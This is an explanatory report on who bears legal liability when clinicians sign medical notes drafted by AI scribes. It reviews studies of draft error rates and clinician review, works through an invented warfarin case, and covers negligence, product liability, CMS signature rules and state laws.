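# Who Is Liable When Clinicians Sign Medical Notes Drafted by AI

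## How an AI-drafted note is made, signed and relied on

An AI scribe is software that records a clinical visit and drafts the medical note from the conversation. A clinician is supposed to review the draft, correct it and sign it electronically. That signature (the sign-off) makes the draft part of the patient's medical record. Doctors have long had help with their notes from typists and from human scribes who sit in on the visit, but an AI scribe is a software company's product. If an error in the note injures a patient, a US court may have to decide who pays: the clinician who signed, the hospital or practice that deployed the tool (the institution), the company that sold it (the vendor), or some combination of them.

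AI documentation tools are now common, but estimates of their use depend on what is counted. Payerchin (2026), in *Who's really liable when your AI scribe makes a mistake?*, described them as close to standard equipment in primary care. Surveys of physicians across all specialties show lower use. The American Medical Association (AMA), the largest US physicians' organization, surveyed doctors in January and February 2026. In its *2026 Physician Survey on Augmented Intelligence* (2026), 28% reported using AI to document billing codes, charts or visit notes, up from 21% in 2024. Doximity, a professional network for physicians, asked a narrower question and found that 29% used voice-based documentation tools such as AI scribes in January 2026, up from 20% the previous April. Vaidya (2026), in *Despite concerns, AI becomes daily fixture in physician workflows*, reported that more than half of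 physicians use AI daily, but that figure includes literature searches and every other use.

Many US hospitals have adopted AI scribes, but their clinicians may still write most notes without them. About 42% of US hospitals use Epic's records software, and 62.6% of those had adopted an AI scribe or similar tool by June 2025, according to TechTarget's *Two-thirds of Epic hospitals have adopted ambient AI tools*. One academic health system offered a scribe to more than 2,400 clinicians in January 2025, and by the end of March 20.1% of visit notes involved it, according to *Enterprise-wide simultaneous deployment of ambient scribe technology* (2026).

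### From the microphone to the record

In *Transforming Cardiology with AI*, Meijer and de Jong (2026), two cardiologists at OLVG, a hospital in Amsterdam, describe the process from the user's side. In their setup, the physician opens the patient's chart in Epic, asks for consent and taps a phone, which serves only as a microphone. The physician controls this step, within whatever consent procedure the institution has set. The note will probably lack anything the microphone misses, such as a patient's mumbled words, or a limp or frightened look that the physician notices but doesn't mention aloud.

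When the visit ends, the phone uploads the audio and speech-recognition software turns it into a transcript. The vendor now controls the process. A wrong word in the transcript can carry through into everything built on it. Gerke and Simon (2025) point out in *How Should We Think About Ambient Listening and Transcription Technologies' Influences* that strong accents make such errors more likely if the vendor trained the software on too narrow a range of speech.

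A large language model, a program that generates text by predicting likely continuations, then writes the draft note. At OLVG the draft appears 15 to 60 seconds after the upload. Ursin and Salloch (2026), in *The Ethics of AI Scribes as Epistemic Agents*, stress that the software selects, rearranges and phrases the information rather than just transcribing it, so design choices determine what is worth keeping. The vendor makes most of these choices, though the institution can affect the result by deciding whether the scribe has access to the patient's chart. With that access, Meijer and de Jong explain, the software can match a spoken "diuretic" to the patient's documented prescription for furosemide, 20 mg once a day. A standalone recorder has only the conversation. The trade news site Healthcare Dive reported that the same tool run twice on the same visit produces two different notes. This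 variation makes the tool's failures hard to predict from a test.

Early versions of these products typically had another safeguard, a person at an outside company who reviewed the recording, transcript and note before the physician saw them. Newer versions skip that review, according to Gerke and Simon. The clinician who signs is therefore often the only person to read the draft before it enters the record.

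The clinician reviews and signs the note, but the institution decides how much time the schedule leaves for this. Verification means comparing the draft with what people said and did in the visit, and correcting it. Nominal sign-off, at the other extreme, is a signature without a check that could catch a serious error. Meijer and de Jong admit that specialists tend to sign junior doctors' notes after a quick scan. They found this habit unsafe with AI drafts and concluded that every line needs reading. Reading every line somewhat lengthened the gap between their appointments.

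A clinician who reads every line can spot a false statement, but can notice an omission only by remembering the missing detail or going back to the recording. OLVG deletes its recordings after a week. Gerke and Simon note that once the audio is gone, finding an error depends on the physician's memory unless somebody has already checked the transcript.

Once a note is signed, a downstream clinician, meaning a later clinician who relies on it, usually has no way to compare it with the original conversation. Billing staff take codes from the note, and Ursin and Salloch also list insurers, hospital managers and patients among its readers. Software uses the record too. A program that checks new prescriptions for dangerous combinations can only compare them with the drugs on file, and an AI scribe with access to the chart may draw on this note when it drafts the next one. An error missed at sign-off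 can therefore reappear where nobody has a reason to doubt it.

Patients sometimes catch mistakes that a health professional has missed. *What does the public think about AI scribe use in healthcare?* (2026), by Healthwatch, the statutory patient watchdog for England, includes accounts from several patients who did. One of them, who had received a summary with a wrong diagnosis, worked in healthcare.

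### Omission, fabrication and substitution

An omission is an error in which the draft leaves out something clinically relevant. *AI scribes are getting drug names and diagnoses wrong in NHS records* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes two examples from a Healthwatch warning. In the first, from England, a consultant told a patient to seek a repeat prescription for migraine medication, but the summary left out the instruction. In the second, the scribe dropped the word "null" from a test result that read "null demyelination", and the patient was told they had demyelination, the nerve damage that underlies multiple sclerosis.

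In a fabrication, often called a hallucination, the draft states something that nobody said or did. Stanciuc describes a note that recorded a doctor advising a patient to continue taking Prozac, although the doctor had neither prescribed nor discussed the drug. *One note in three* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026) ran 142 recorded or scripted consultations through three commercial scribes. Two of the products wrote up physical examinations for telephone calls. During one call, the clinician said they would normally examine the patient at this point but could not do so by phone, and the note still included an examination section describing the patient's rash.

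A substitution replaces what someone said with a false statement. Meijer and de Jong saw pantoprazole, a drug for stomach acid, turn into *plantenzorg*, Dutch for "plant care". Nebivolol, a heart drug, became a Dutch phrase meaning that the patient "reports no fun". A physician who reads the line about plant care will probably notice the error, although the two cardiologists warn that people easily read past such mistakes because they don't expect them. A plausible substitute is worse because it doesn't look out of place in a medication list. Fox and colleagues found a note in which ibuprofen, which the patient took for menstrual cramps, had become nifedipine, a blood-pressure drug that nobody had mentioned.

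These examples show what kinds of error occur, but not how often. Healthwatch gathered its accounts partly through a self-selecting survey that drew 44 stories, and it says it is unclear whether AI scribes produce more or fewer inaccuracies than clinicians writing their own notes. Fox and colleagues found at least one verified failure in 31% of notes, but they used no live patients, and the figure varies greatly with how strict the reviewer is.

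### A missing blood thinner

The rest of this report uses an invented case to show how the law treats each party. A woman sees her physician at a hospital-owned practice. She mentions during the visit that another clinic put her on warfarin last week. Warfarin is a blood thinner, and several common antibiotics strengthen its effect, sometimes enough to cause dangerous bleeding. The prescription is not yet in her chart at the practice.

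A patient mentions that she takes warfarin, a blood thinner. The AI scribe records her remark, but the draft note omits it. The physician, who heard her say it, signs the note within seconds. Some days later the patient returns with an infection and sees the physician's colleague. Relying on the signed note, which lists no blood thinner, the colleague prescribes an antibiotic that interacts with warfarin, and the patient bleeds.

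The facts are ordinary. Healthcare Dive uses a similar scenario, in which a scribe leaves out a medication and a drug interaction follows, to show how these tools could lead to a malpractice claim. Neither access to the chart nor an automatic interaction check would have saved the patient, because the warfarin was not in the chart. Only the physician was in a position to correct the draft, with the conversation still fresh in mind, but did not do so. Still, the physician did not write the draft, the hospital chose the software, and the colleague could have asked the patient what she was taking.

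### The legal terms

Her most familiar claim would be negligence, meaning that a failure to take reasonable care harmed her. WJLTA's *Malpractice Risks Associated with AI Generated Clinical Notes*, a post on a law journal's blog, lists four things a malpractice plaintiff must typically prove: the physician owed the patient a duty of care, the physician breached that duty, the breach caused the injury, and the law compensates that kind of injury.

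In the warfarin case, duty is easy to establish because the plaintiff was the physician's patient, and courts have held that physicians owe a duty to prepare competent medical records. To decide whether the physician breached that duty, a court compares what the physician did with the standard of care, which is the care a competent clinician in the same field would give in the circumstances. The signature is relevant to breach but does not settle it. The defense would probably focus on causation. The plaintiff has to show that if the note had listed warfarin, the colleague would have chosen another drug or at least monitored her blood, and the physician's lawyers will say that the colleague should have asked what she was taking.

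Vicarious liability makes an employer liable for its employees' negligence at work. If the hospital employs the physician, the patient can claim against the hospital for the careless signature even if the hospital itself did nothing wrong. The patient could bring a separate claim for ordinary negligence if the hospital was careless in choosing or supervising the AI scribe.

Product liability holds makers and sellers responsible for harm caused by a defective product, and it is the natural basis for a claim against the vendor. Some product claims require proof that the company was careless. Others fall under strict liability, so the patient would not have to prove carelessness, only that the scribe was defective and that the defect injured her. This helps a patient who cannot see how the vendor developed the software. But a court would have to treat the software as a product and accept that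 omitting a drug is a defect in a tool whose vendor expects a clinician to correct its drafts.

More than one of these claims can succeed over the same injury, and the same fact can help one defendant while it hurts another. For example, evidence that the physician signed the note within seconds hurts the physician's case, and the vendor will want to use it in its own defense.

### No malpractice ruling so far

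No court is publicly known to have decided a case like hers. In September 2026 Healthcare Dive reported that there were no public malpractice cases tied to AI scribes, and no named case appears to have surfaced between then and early December. Bill Satterwhite, a physician and lawyer at Huron Consulting Group, cautioned in the same report that this "doesn't mean there are zero", because such suits take a long time to work through the courts. A claim settled before anyone files suit may never become public. The lack of public cases is therefore weak evidence that the notes are harmless, especially since much of the adoption is recent.

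The disputes that have reached court concern the recording. In *Raphael v. Mantei*, a patient in Washington state sought the audio of her telehealth visit. On August 7, 2026, a trial judge ruled that the recording served an "administrative purpose" and that state law gave her no right to it. In *Patients don't have right to ambient AI recordings, court says*, Henry calls this one of the first rulings in the country on ambient AI. Other patients have sued over privacy. One alleges that a Sharp HealthCare clinic in San Diego recorded an appointment without consent (Becker's, *Patient sues Sharp HealthCare over ambient AI use*). Feldesman's *Health Care Providers Face Lawsuit Over Use of AI Note-Taking Platform* (2026) covers a similar complaint against Sutter Health and Memorial Healthcare Services. Plaintiffs in a class action allege that Dayton Children's Hospital let its vendor take recordings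 offsite and use them to improve the vendor's products (Van Alstin, 2026, *Children's hospital sued for allegedly sharing patient conversations to train AI model*).

None of these suits depends on a mistake in a note. When the AMA asked physicians to rank seven regulatory actions that would increase their trust in AI, clear liability frameworks had the highest average rank, and 31% of physicians put them first. For now, a lawyer advising the woman on warfarin would have to argue from older cases about careless records, employers and defective products.

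## How often drafts are wrong and how often clinicians catch the errors

The risk to patients from AI scribes depends on how often drafts contain serious errors and how often clinicians remove those errors before signing. Suppose 5% of drafts contain a serious error. If clinicians catch nine in ten of these errors, one in 200 signed notes will still contain one, but if they catch only three in ten, the same software will lead to seven in 200.

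Researchers have studied the drafts many times but know far less about how often clinicians correct the errors in them. In a pilot with real patients, about one draft in 20 contained an error that could cause serious harm if left uncorrected. No published study appears to have followed known errors from an AI scribe's draft into the signed note, so the share that clinicians catch is unknown. In the closest experiment, which used AI-drafted messages to patients, most physicians missed each planted error.

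### Serious errors in drafts

The one-in-20 figure comes from *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI* (Taylor, Jost and colleagues, 2026), which describes a two-month pilot at UC Davis Health, an academic health system in California, in the summer of 2024. Thirty-one volunteer physicians used an AI scribe for 7,545 notes and rated 356 of the drafts. They looked for omissions, fabrications, bias and what the researchers call accidental inclusions, where the draft misuses something people actually said. They scored each error from 0 to 5 for the harm it could do if nobody corrected it.

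Omissions were the most common problem, appearing in 18% of the drafts. Fabrications appeared in 11.5% and accidental inclusions in 9.3%. Most errors were mild, but 19 drafts (5.3%) had at least one that the physician scored 4 or 5 for severity. One draft incorrectly listed the patient as having diabetes. Another included an instruction to start aspirin for ankle pain, which was not the plan, and a third left out a CT scan the physician had discussed. Fabrications were more likely than omissions to be serious, with 9 of 41 scoring 4 or 5, compared with 7 of 64 omissions.

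The 5.3% figure rests on only 19 cases, so allowing for chance alone, the true rate could be from about 3% to 8%. The physicians were early adopters, and most rated fewer drafts than the 20 they had agreed to. They also judged their own visits from memory, typically about four hours later. If a draft left something out and the physician had forgotten it too, the error wasn't counted, so the true rate may well be higher.

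In *Evaluating the Quality and Safety of Ambient Digital Scribe Platforms*, Anderson, Mohan and colleagues (2025) avoided the memory problem by checking each draft against a list of key facts that clinical experts had drawn up for the visit. They played recordings of 14 simulated visits to five scribes, four commercial and one free. On average, the drafts omitted or misstated 26.3% of the key facts. The rate was 16.7% for the best product and 46.1% for the free one. Omissions made up about three-quarters of all the errors.

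Two clinicians then rated the potential harm of each error. They found an average of three errors per draft that could cause moderate to severe harm. This isn't directly comparable to the one draft in 20 at UC Davis, where the threshold for harm was higher. Across the 70 drafts, 13 errors had the potential for severe harm or death, and six of those came from the free product. The other seven were in the 56 commercial drafts, so at most one commercial draft in eight contained such an error.

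Some of these errors were alarming. Two scribes left out a pregnant patient's aspirin allergy. In a case of pneumonia with sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, the clinician planned to admit the patient immediately and start a specific antibiotic. The free scribe wrote that the clinician would consider admission and would start antibiotics only if an infection was confirmed. A routine clinic sees few such emergencies, so the one-in-eight figure is probably too high for everyday practice. On the other hand, the researchers ran the test in a quiet room with the phone about a foot from the speaker, and conditions in many exam rooms are harder for the software.

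The same test showed that results for one product are a poor guide to results for another. Only 35.8% of the key facts were correct in all five scribes' notes, while roughly 60% were correct in some products' notes and wrong or missing in others. The four products that supplied transcripts averaged about 14 errors per transcript, but only a fifth of these errors reached the note. Anderson and colleagues suggest that the language model may compensate for some speech-recognition mistakes. It also adds errors when selecting what to include.

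In Biro's earlier simulation of two commercial scribes (2025), physicians found an average of 2.88 errors per note, and omissions were again the most frequent kind. *Evaluating the Usability, Technical Performance, and Accuracy of Artificial Intelligence Scribes* rated the notes from six scribes used in Canadian primary care good to excellent but still found persistent omissions. The UC Davis pilot and the five-scribe test used products from 2024 or early 2025. Current versions may do better, although errors were still common in the 2026 study by Fox and colleagues.

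### Would a clinician have written a better note?

An error rate for AI drafts is hard to interpret without one for notes that clinicians write themselves. Researchers at the Veterans Health Administration, which runs hospitals and clinics for US veterans, compared both kinds of notes in an April 2026 study in the *Annals of Internal Medicine*. They gave recordings of five simulated primary care visits to 11 commercial AI scribes and 18 clinicians, including physicians, pharmacists and nurse care managers. Thirty raters scored the notes without knowing which were AI-generated, according to the University of Washington's *AI scribe tools produce lower quality medical notes compared to human clinicians* (2026).

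The clinicians' notes scored higher than the AI notes for all five visits in epocrates' *AI ambient dictation falls short of human notes in primary care* (2026). On a 50-point scale, they averaged 42.2 against 34.8 for a visit about chest pain and 38.4 against 32.8 for one about heart failure. The widest gap, 43.8 against 20.3, was for a visit about back pain, where the recording had background noise.

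These scores measure the quality of a note rather than the danger it poses to patients. A disorganized note loses points even if everything in it is true, and nobody can convert a 23-point gap into a number of injured patients. The clinicians also worked from recordings, without the pressures of a real clinic. Hospitals can't use the results to choose a product because, as Federal Practitioner reported, contract terms prevented the researchers from interpreting the results for specific vendors.

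Notes that clinicians write under ordinary conditions also have gaps. In *Performance, acceptability, and impact of ambient listening scribe technology*, evaluators compared 18 pairs of notes, each with an AI note and a clinician's note from the same outpatient appointment. The AI notes averaged 37.06 out of 40 and the clinicians' notes 34.6. The clinicians' notes were slightly more accurate (4.83 out of 5, against 4.67), but the AI notes were clearly more thorough (4.56 against 3.94). Eighteen pairs are too few to be conclusive, but a clinician with a full waiting room plausibly writes down less than one working from a recording, which may partly explain why the two studies disagree.

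*Ambient Documentation Systems in Emergency Medicine*, a review of the research, covers a study that compared AI and human scribes across 710 emergency department visits. The notes were of similar quality for adults, but the AI notes were worse for children. Physicians using the AI scribe also typed more of the note themselves and spent longer on it.

AI drafts regularly contain errors, some of them dangerous, though the evidence does not show that they are always worse than what they replace. Every vendor's answer to these errors is that a clinician will review the draft.

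### Why omissions are so hard to catch

Reading every line exposes false statements but not omissions. Anderson and colleagues point out that to correct an omission, the clinician must notice that a detail is missing and remember what it was. Sorin and Klang conclude in *AI Scribe Safety* (2026) that clinician review is necessary but cannot catch every flaw.

The draft's fluency makes this worse. Maxim Topaz, who studies AI at Columbia University's nursing school, told Federal Practitioner that AI scribes "tend to fill gaps with plausible-sounding language", which can hide what is missing. An AI scribe usually produces a finished paragraph even where a human note-taker who lost track of the conversation might leave a blank or a question mark.

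In the warfarin case, every line of the draft could have been true, including a medication list that correctly named each of the patient's long-standing drugs. A physician who checked those entries one by one would have found nothing wrong. To catch the error, the physician would have had to recall what the patient said about her medicines that day before looking at the list.

The two main studies of drafts suggest that physicians may miss some omissions when they rely on memory. At UC Davis, where physicians did so, omissions were 64 of the 142 errors, or 45%. In the test by Anderson and colleagues, where the graders had a list of facts, the share was 76%. The lower share at UC Davis is what one would expect if physicians tend to forget some of the things a draft leaves out, but the studies also used different products and definitions, so memory may explain only part of the gap.

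AI scribes may also weaken the memory that this kind of checking depends on. Ketchersid, Jost and colleagues (2026), in *Implementation Evaluation of an AI Scribing Tool in the Ambulatory Setting*, interviewed 25 physicians at UC Davis after the scribe had spread beyond the pilot. Some said it reduced their need to remember details or type during the visit. This probably lets physicians pay more attention to the patient, but a physician who hasn't tried to remember the details is less able to notice when the draft omits one.

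### An experiment with planted errors

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. Ekstrom (2026) observes in *Beyond Time Saved* that researchers have described it well for decision support software, which gives clinicians advice such as a warning or a suggested diagnosis. It is an open question whether the bias works the same way for notes. A draft note is mostly correct and describes a visit the clinician has just conducted. That might make a false statement easier to notice, or it might make the clinician more likely to accept it.

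The direct way to measure how often clinicians catch errors is to plant some in drafts and count how many they miss. Biro and colleagues did this in a 2025 study in *npj Digital Medicine*, using replies to patient portal messages. Twenty primary care physicians from 13 clinical sites reviewed 18 patient messages with AI-drafted replies, according to PCMedProject's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*. Four of the replies contained errors, either false statements or potentially harmful omissions.

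*AI tools help draft patient messages but may introduce critical errors* (epocrates, 2025) reports that 13 to 15 of the 20 physicians failed to deal adequately with the errors in the drafts, which implies a catch rate of 25% to 35%. Medical Economics reported that all but one of the physicians sent at least one reply containing an error. Even so, 75% of the physicians considered the drafts safe.

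The physicians sent between 35% and 45% of the faulty drafts without changing anything. If that range holds for each error, seven to nine physicians sent each faulty draft unedited. Since 13 to 15 missed each error, at least four must have edited the draft but left the error in.

Two differences suggest that physicians would catch more errors in real notes than these physicians caught in messages. A physician who reviews a note was present for the conversation, whereas these physicians were answering fictitious patients they had never met. They may also have been less careful than they would be at work, because nothing bad could happen to those patients.

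But other differences suggest that errors are harder to catch in notes. A note is usually longer than a portal message (the drafts in the five-scribe test averaged 444 words), so an error is easier to miss. Serious errors are also rarer in notes, which makes it harder to stay alert for them. The experimenters put an error in four of 18 replies, while a physician using a scribe like the one at UC Davis might sign 20 notes before seeing a serious error.

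Clinicians also seem to treat the two kinds of draft differently. *Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication* (2025) found that clinicians at a large New York City health system used only 19.4% of AI-drafted replies. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* likewise found low use in real-world pilots and a near-universal need to edit the drafts before sending them. Clinicians who recorded a visit to avoid writing the note have much more reason to keep the draft than those who can ignore a drafted reply and type two sentences instead.

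The experiment is therefore strong evidence that physicians can miss most of the serious errors in AI text they have agreed to review, but weak evidence of the exact share they catch in notes. They might catch far more than 25% to 35% of fabrications in notes and still miss many omissions.

### What clinicians report, and what they change

*Ambient AI in primary care* (Blease, Kharko and colleagues, 2026) reports an August 2025 survey of 1,003 UK general practitioners, 141 of whom used an AI scribe. Of these users, 41% said they corrected nearly all of the documentation it generated, which is the best evidence against the idea that doctors sign drafts without checking them. Another 16% said they corrected 10% of it or less.

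About a third of users (32%) saw errors often or always, and 14% rated the errors they saw as significant to critical. Errors were more common when several people were in the room, when the patient had a complex history and when the patient's first language was not English. Still, 55% rated the scribe's output as better than standard medical documentation.

These answers leave out any errors the GPs failed to notice. The 16% who rarely make corrections might have straightforward patients and a well-configured product, they might let small mistakes go, or they might not be reading very carefully. The survey cannot separate these groups. It also relied on volunteers from an online network for doctors, who may be keener on technology than most GPs.

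Software can count edits without relying on anyone's memory, but the counts are just as ambiguous. In the UC Davis pilot, vendor data on 960 notes showed that physicians changed a median of 9% of the words and left 14.9% of the notes unedited. Some of the unedited notes may have been signed without a careful reading. But physicians who rated drafts in the same pilot found nothing wrong with 68% of them, so a careful reader could also have left many drafts unedited.

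Heavy editing doesn't prove that a physician verified the draft either, because a physician can rewrite a third of a note for style without checking whether a drug is missing. The otolaryngologists (ear, nose and throat specialists) in the pilot changed a median of 34.4% of the words, compared with 8.3% for the family physicians. Yet they gave a perfect score to all 26 of the drafts they rated, so they were apparently editing for style or format, though only three otolaryngologists took part.

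The edit rate is more useful when an institution tracks it over time. Taylor and colleagues recommend watching for changes in the share of notes that physicians edit heavily or not at all. If a physician changed 15% of the words in January and 2% in June, and the software stayed the same, the physician has probably become less vigilant. The Texas Medical Liability Trust, a malpractice insurer, warned that clinicians may spend less time and effort on review as they come to rely on scribes, Healthcare Dive reported.

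The time physicians spend in a note limits how much checking they can do. *Ambient AI Scribes in Clinical Practice* (2025) describes a randomized trial in which 238 physicians in 14 specialties used one of two AI scribes or worked as usual. With one of the scribes, average time per note fell from 4 minutes 30 seconds to 3 minutes 49 seconds, according to Medical Economics (2026). That time covers all the physician's work in the note, including reading, correcting and adding text, so it doesn't isolate review time.

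The average physician in that trial had time to read every line of a 444-word draft and correct it, since reading one takes just under two minutes at an ordinary speed of about 240 words a minute. The physician in the warfarin case signed within seconds and could not have read the whole note.

Thorough review can use up the time the software is supposed to save. Clinicians quoted in *Clinician Experiences With Ambient Scribe Technology to Assist With Documentation Burden* described substantial editing and proofreading that sometimes offset the time saved. At UC Davis, some physicians told Ketchersid and colleagues that they proofread very carefully because they feared lawsuits, and the researchers found that this perceived need for vigilance limited adoption. The physicians most determined to check drafts may therefore be among the least likely to use the software.

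### Errors in colleagues' notes

Most of the physicians in those interviews described their approach as "trust but verify". Some admitted that they trusted the scribe more than they should. One called their trust "maybe too high" but said they always looked at the assessment and plan, the part of the note that sets out the diagnosis and what to do next. Another presumed that the scribe understood Pashto. Ketchersid and colleagues point out that a physician who doesn't speak the patient's language has no way to verify the scribe's note.

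The physicians' comments about other people's notes are more revealing, because they didn't require admitting their own mistakes. Several described notes that colleagues had signed without noticing errors. One had received a note in which a primary care physician appeared to make recommendations that would normally require a surgical specialist, and assumed the scribe had written them and the physician had left them in by mistake. Another had started to second-guess AI-drafted notes in general, not knowing how well others proofread them.

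Interviews with 25 people at one health system cannot show how common this is, but online discussions among clinicians suggest that it also happens outside UC Davis. *Evaluation of Socio‐Technical Mechanisms Shaping AI Scribe Documentation Failures* (Atiku, Owolanke and Olakotan, 2026) analyzed 162 threads from medical forums on Reddit. In these accounts, whether an error stayed in the note depended on time pressure, individual checking habits and how well the scribe fitted the records system. Reddit posts are anonymous and tend to come from people with unusually good or bad experiences, so they are better evidence of how errors get through than of how often they do.

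Physicians were signing notes with errors long before AI scribes were in use. Anderson and colleagues cite earlier research on dictated notes that found errors in 4.8% to 71% of signed notes. The range is probably so wide because the research teams defined errors differently. Anderson and colleagues also cite a study of notes produced with speech recognition, in which clinically significant errors remained even after both a professional transcriptionist and the physician had reviewed them. Many AI-drafted notes are now reviewed only by the physician.

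Dictated notes are also easier to proofread. A physician who dictates chooses what goes into the note, so the software's mistakes are mostly wrong or missing words in sentences the physician has just composed. With an AI scribe, the software first selects what to leave out. If proofreading was unreliable for dictated notes, there is little reason to expect it to work better on omissions the physician didn't choose.

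Taylor Anderson, the lead researcher on the five-scribe test, told Federal Practitioner that there was no current research on "the postediting note that would actually go into the chart". Sorin and Klang want studies to follow errors from the visit through the draft and the signed note, and on into referrals, orders and later notes. Comparing drafts with final notes would be easy, since the vendor at UC Davis already did this to calculate the edit rate. But both versions can omit the same information, and researchers would need the recording or another reliable account of what the patient said to find the omission.

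## The signing clinician: negligence and the effect of a signature

A clinician who signs an AI-drafted note takes responsibility for its contents. A patient injured by an error in the note must still prove negligence, and the signature alone does not prove it. The signature shows who was supposed to check the draft, but not how carefully that person read it or whether a careful reading would have prevented the injury.

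### The four elements in the warfarin case

Duty is unlikely to be disputed in the warfarin case, so the argument starts with breach. The patient's lawyer can argue both that the physician reviewed the draft carelessly, signing it within seconds, and that the physician kept a careless record by not making sure the chart included warfarin after hearing that the patient was taking it. WJLTA notes that failing to document clinically relevant information may be a breach, and that AI scribes do not change this responsibility.

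The choice between these descriptions matters for causation. If the claim is careless review, the defense can argue that a proper review would have changed nothing, because the draft contained no false statement and a physician who read every line might have signed the same note. Research showing how easily clinicians miss errors in AI drafts would help that defense. It would help much less against a claim of careless record-keeping, because the patient told the physician about the warfarin in person, and the physician could have added it to her medication list before the draft existed.

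She must also prove that the colleague would have read a correct record and acted on it, and that the antibiotic caused the bleeding. Warfarin can cause bleeding on its own, so both sides would want to know how her blood's clotting changed after she started the antibiotic. She only needs to show that her account is more likely than not to be true.

The last element is damage, which she clearly suffered. But if the colleague had asked about her medicines and chosen another drug, the same careless signature would have harmed nobody, and she would have no malpractice claim. Most unread notes probably cause no harm. WJLTA considers the full sequence from error to injury unlikely in any individual case but warns that small risks add up over many visits.

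Courts have accepted that a bad record caused an injury when it led to surgery on the wrong part of the body or to an unnecessary operation, according to WJLTA. The causal link can be just as clear with drug errors. In 2012 an Alabama jury awarded $140 million over the death of a woman with diabetes, after a transcription service had turned a dictated insulin dose of 8 units into 80. The effect of a wrong dose is easier to trace than that of a drug left out of the record, because the staff who give the wrong dose are following the record. With an omission, the jury has to decide what a clinician would have done with information they never saw.

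### What a signature proves

The main federal rule on signing hospital records, 42 CFR 482.24, is a condition of taking part in Medicare, the public insurance program for older and disabled Americans. It requires hospitals to keep "accurately written" records. Every entry must be legible, complete, dated and timed, and the person responsible for the service must authenticate it on paper or electronically.

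WJLTA describes this as a rule that the responsible person must review and sign each entry, but the regulation's standard for entries does not mention review. The review requirement comes from guidance for hospital inspectors issued by the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), the agency that runs Medicare. CMS's *Revised Appendix A, Interpretive Guidelines for Hospitals* (2009) tells hospitals to require each author to take "a specific action to verify" that the entry is theirs and is accurate. The guidance also rules out systems in which clinicians authenticate entries they cannot yet see, or in which failing to object within a set time counts as approval. A hospital would therefore not comply if its AI scribe filed every draft automatically unless the physician objected within a day.

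A physician who clicks "sign" on a visible draft, however quickly, probably complies, at least formally. Under the guidance, inspectors are supposed to sample records and check that entries are legible, complete and authenticated after their creation, but they are not instructed to compare a note with what the patient said. An inspector who looked at the warfarin note would see a tidy, signed entry.

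The rule also has limits as a basis for a lawsuit. It binds hospitals rather than individual physicians, and it would cover the practice in the warfarin case only if the practice operates as part of the hospital. Patients generally cannot sue for a breach of Medicare's conditions, but they can use the rule to explain to a jury what a signature is supposed to mean.

In court, the signature is evidence that the physician confirmed the entry was accurate, which makes it difficult to blame the software alone. A disclaimer at the foot of the note saying that AI drafted it would probably not change this. But the signature doesn't show how carefully the physician checked the draft, or whether they read it at all. To prove breach, the patient's lawyer needs other evidence, such as the physician's testimony about how they normally review notes or a log showing how long the draft was open.

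### How much checking is reasonable

Because there is no ruling on AI scribes, lawyers would have to use ordinary malpractice rules to argue how carefully a clinician must review a draft. In most malpractice cases, expert witnesses tell the jury what competent clinicians in the field do, and courts have traditionally let professional custom set the standard of care. Many states don't require an expert when the carelessness is obvious to a layperson. A patient might argue that signing an unread note is that obvious, but her lawyer would be unwise to go to trial without an expert.

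It isn't clear that any custom exists yet. Doctors in the UK survey by Blease and colleagues varied widely in how much of their scribe's output they corrected. In the United States, nearly half of 3,151 physicians in a Doximity survey said their institution's AI policies were "still evolving", according to PYMNTS's *As AI Listens In on Doctor Visits, States Are Writing the Rules* (2026). A defense expert could testify that many good physicians only skim their drafts, and malpractice law often protects a practice that a respectable minority of the profession follows. It would be harder to find an expert willing to defend not reading the draft at all.

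Skimming might still count as negligence even if it became the custom. The American Law Institute, whose summaries of US law often influence judges, approved its first restatement of medical malpractice law in May 2024. Medical Economics' *The new malpractice frontier* (2025) describes it as a shift away from strict reliance on custom. The restatement invites courts to weigh evidence-based guidelines and contemporary standards even where custom falls short of them. A restatement binds only courts that have adopted it, so the answer may differ from state to state.

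English courts already have a similar rule. *Medical negligence in the age of statistically superior AI* (Berz, 2026) explains that a doctor who follows a practice accepted by a responsible body of medical opinion is normally not negligent, but the practice must also have a logical basis. Courts consider how likely and how serious the harm is, and how much trouble it would take to prevent it.

On that reasoning, the patient has a strong argument about her medication list. Adding a new blood thinner to the list takes a few seconds, and leaving it out can kill someone. Her argument is weaker for a detail of her family history that the draft left out and the physician forgot. Reasonable care does not require perfection, and a physician who compared every draft with a full recording would have little time left for patients.

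In *This Encounter is Being Recorded*, written for the Louisiana malpractice insurer LAMMICO, Tran (2026) advises physicians to review every note before signing. Tran warns that AI scribes may omit important context, attribute a statement to the wrong speaker or turn an uncertain remark into a definite one. Insurers' advice is not law, and insurers have a financial reason to be cautious. Still, a physician whose insurer has warned about omissions can hardly argue that one was unforeseeable.

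A practice can also raise expectations through what it tells patients. TMLT's *Texas physicians must disclose use of AI under new state rules* offers a sample notice stating that the attending provider "must review the transcription" before the notes go into the chart. A patient who received that notice could show it to a jury. Breaking that promise isn't automatically negligence, but the physician would have difficulty arguing that nobody expected a review.

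Medical boards, which license and discipline physicians, also place responsibility on the person who uses the tool. The Federation of State Medical Boards adopted guidance in 2024 that treats physicians as ultimately responsible for their use of AI. Older rules on records still apply. The Texas Medical Board's *Medical Records* rule, which does not mention AI, requires a complete account of each encounter, including the relevant history. The warfarin note would not meet that requirement, whether a person or an AI wrote it. A board can discipline a physician for a poor record even if no patient was injured, but it does not compensate injured patients.

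None of this guidance specifies how to review a draft. A physician could therefore claim to have reviewed one after only reading it for mistakes, which is a poor way to catch a missing drug.

### State laws that require review

In June 2026 Rhode Island became the first state with a law specifically on AI scribes, according to JUCM, an urgent care journal. Providers and facilities that use AI to document visits must notify patients and "review the AI-generated documentation for accuracy after the visit", as quoted in Data Protection Report's *Rhode Island's new AI and healthcare privacy law* (2026). The bill as introduced, the Rhode Island General Assembly's *Use of Artificial Intelligence by Healthcare Providers Notification Act* (2026), required only notice, and legislators added the review duty later.

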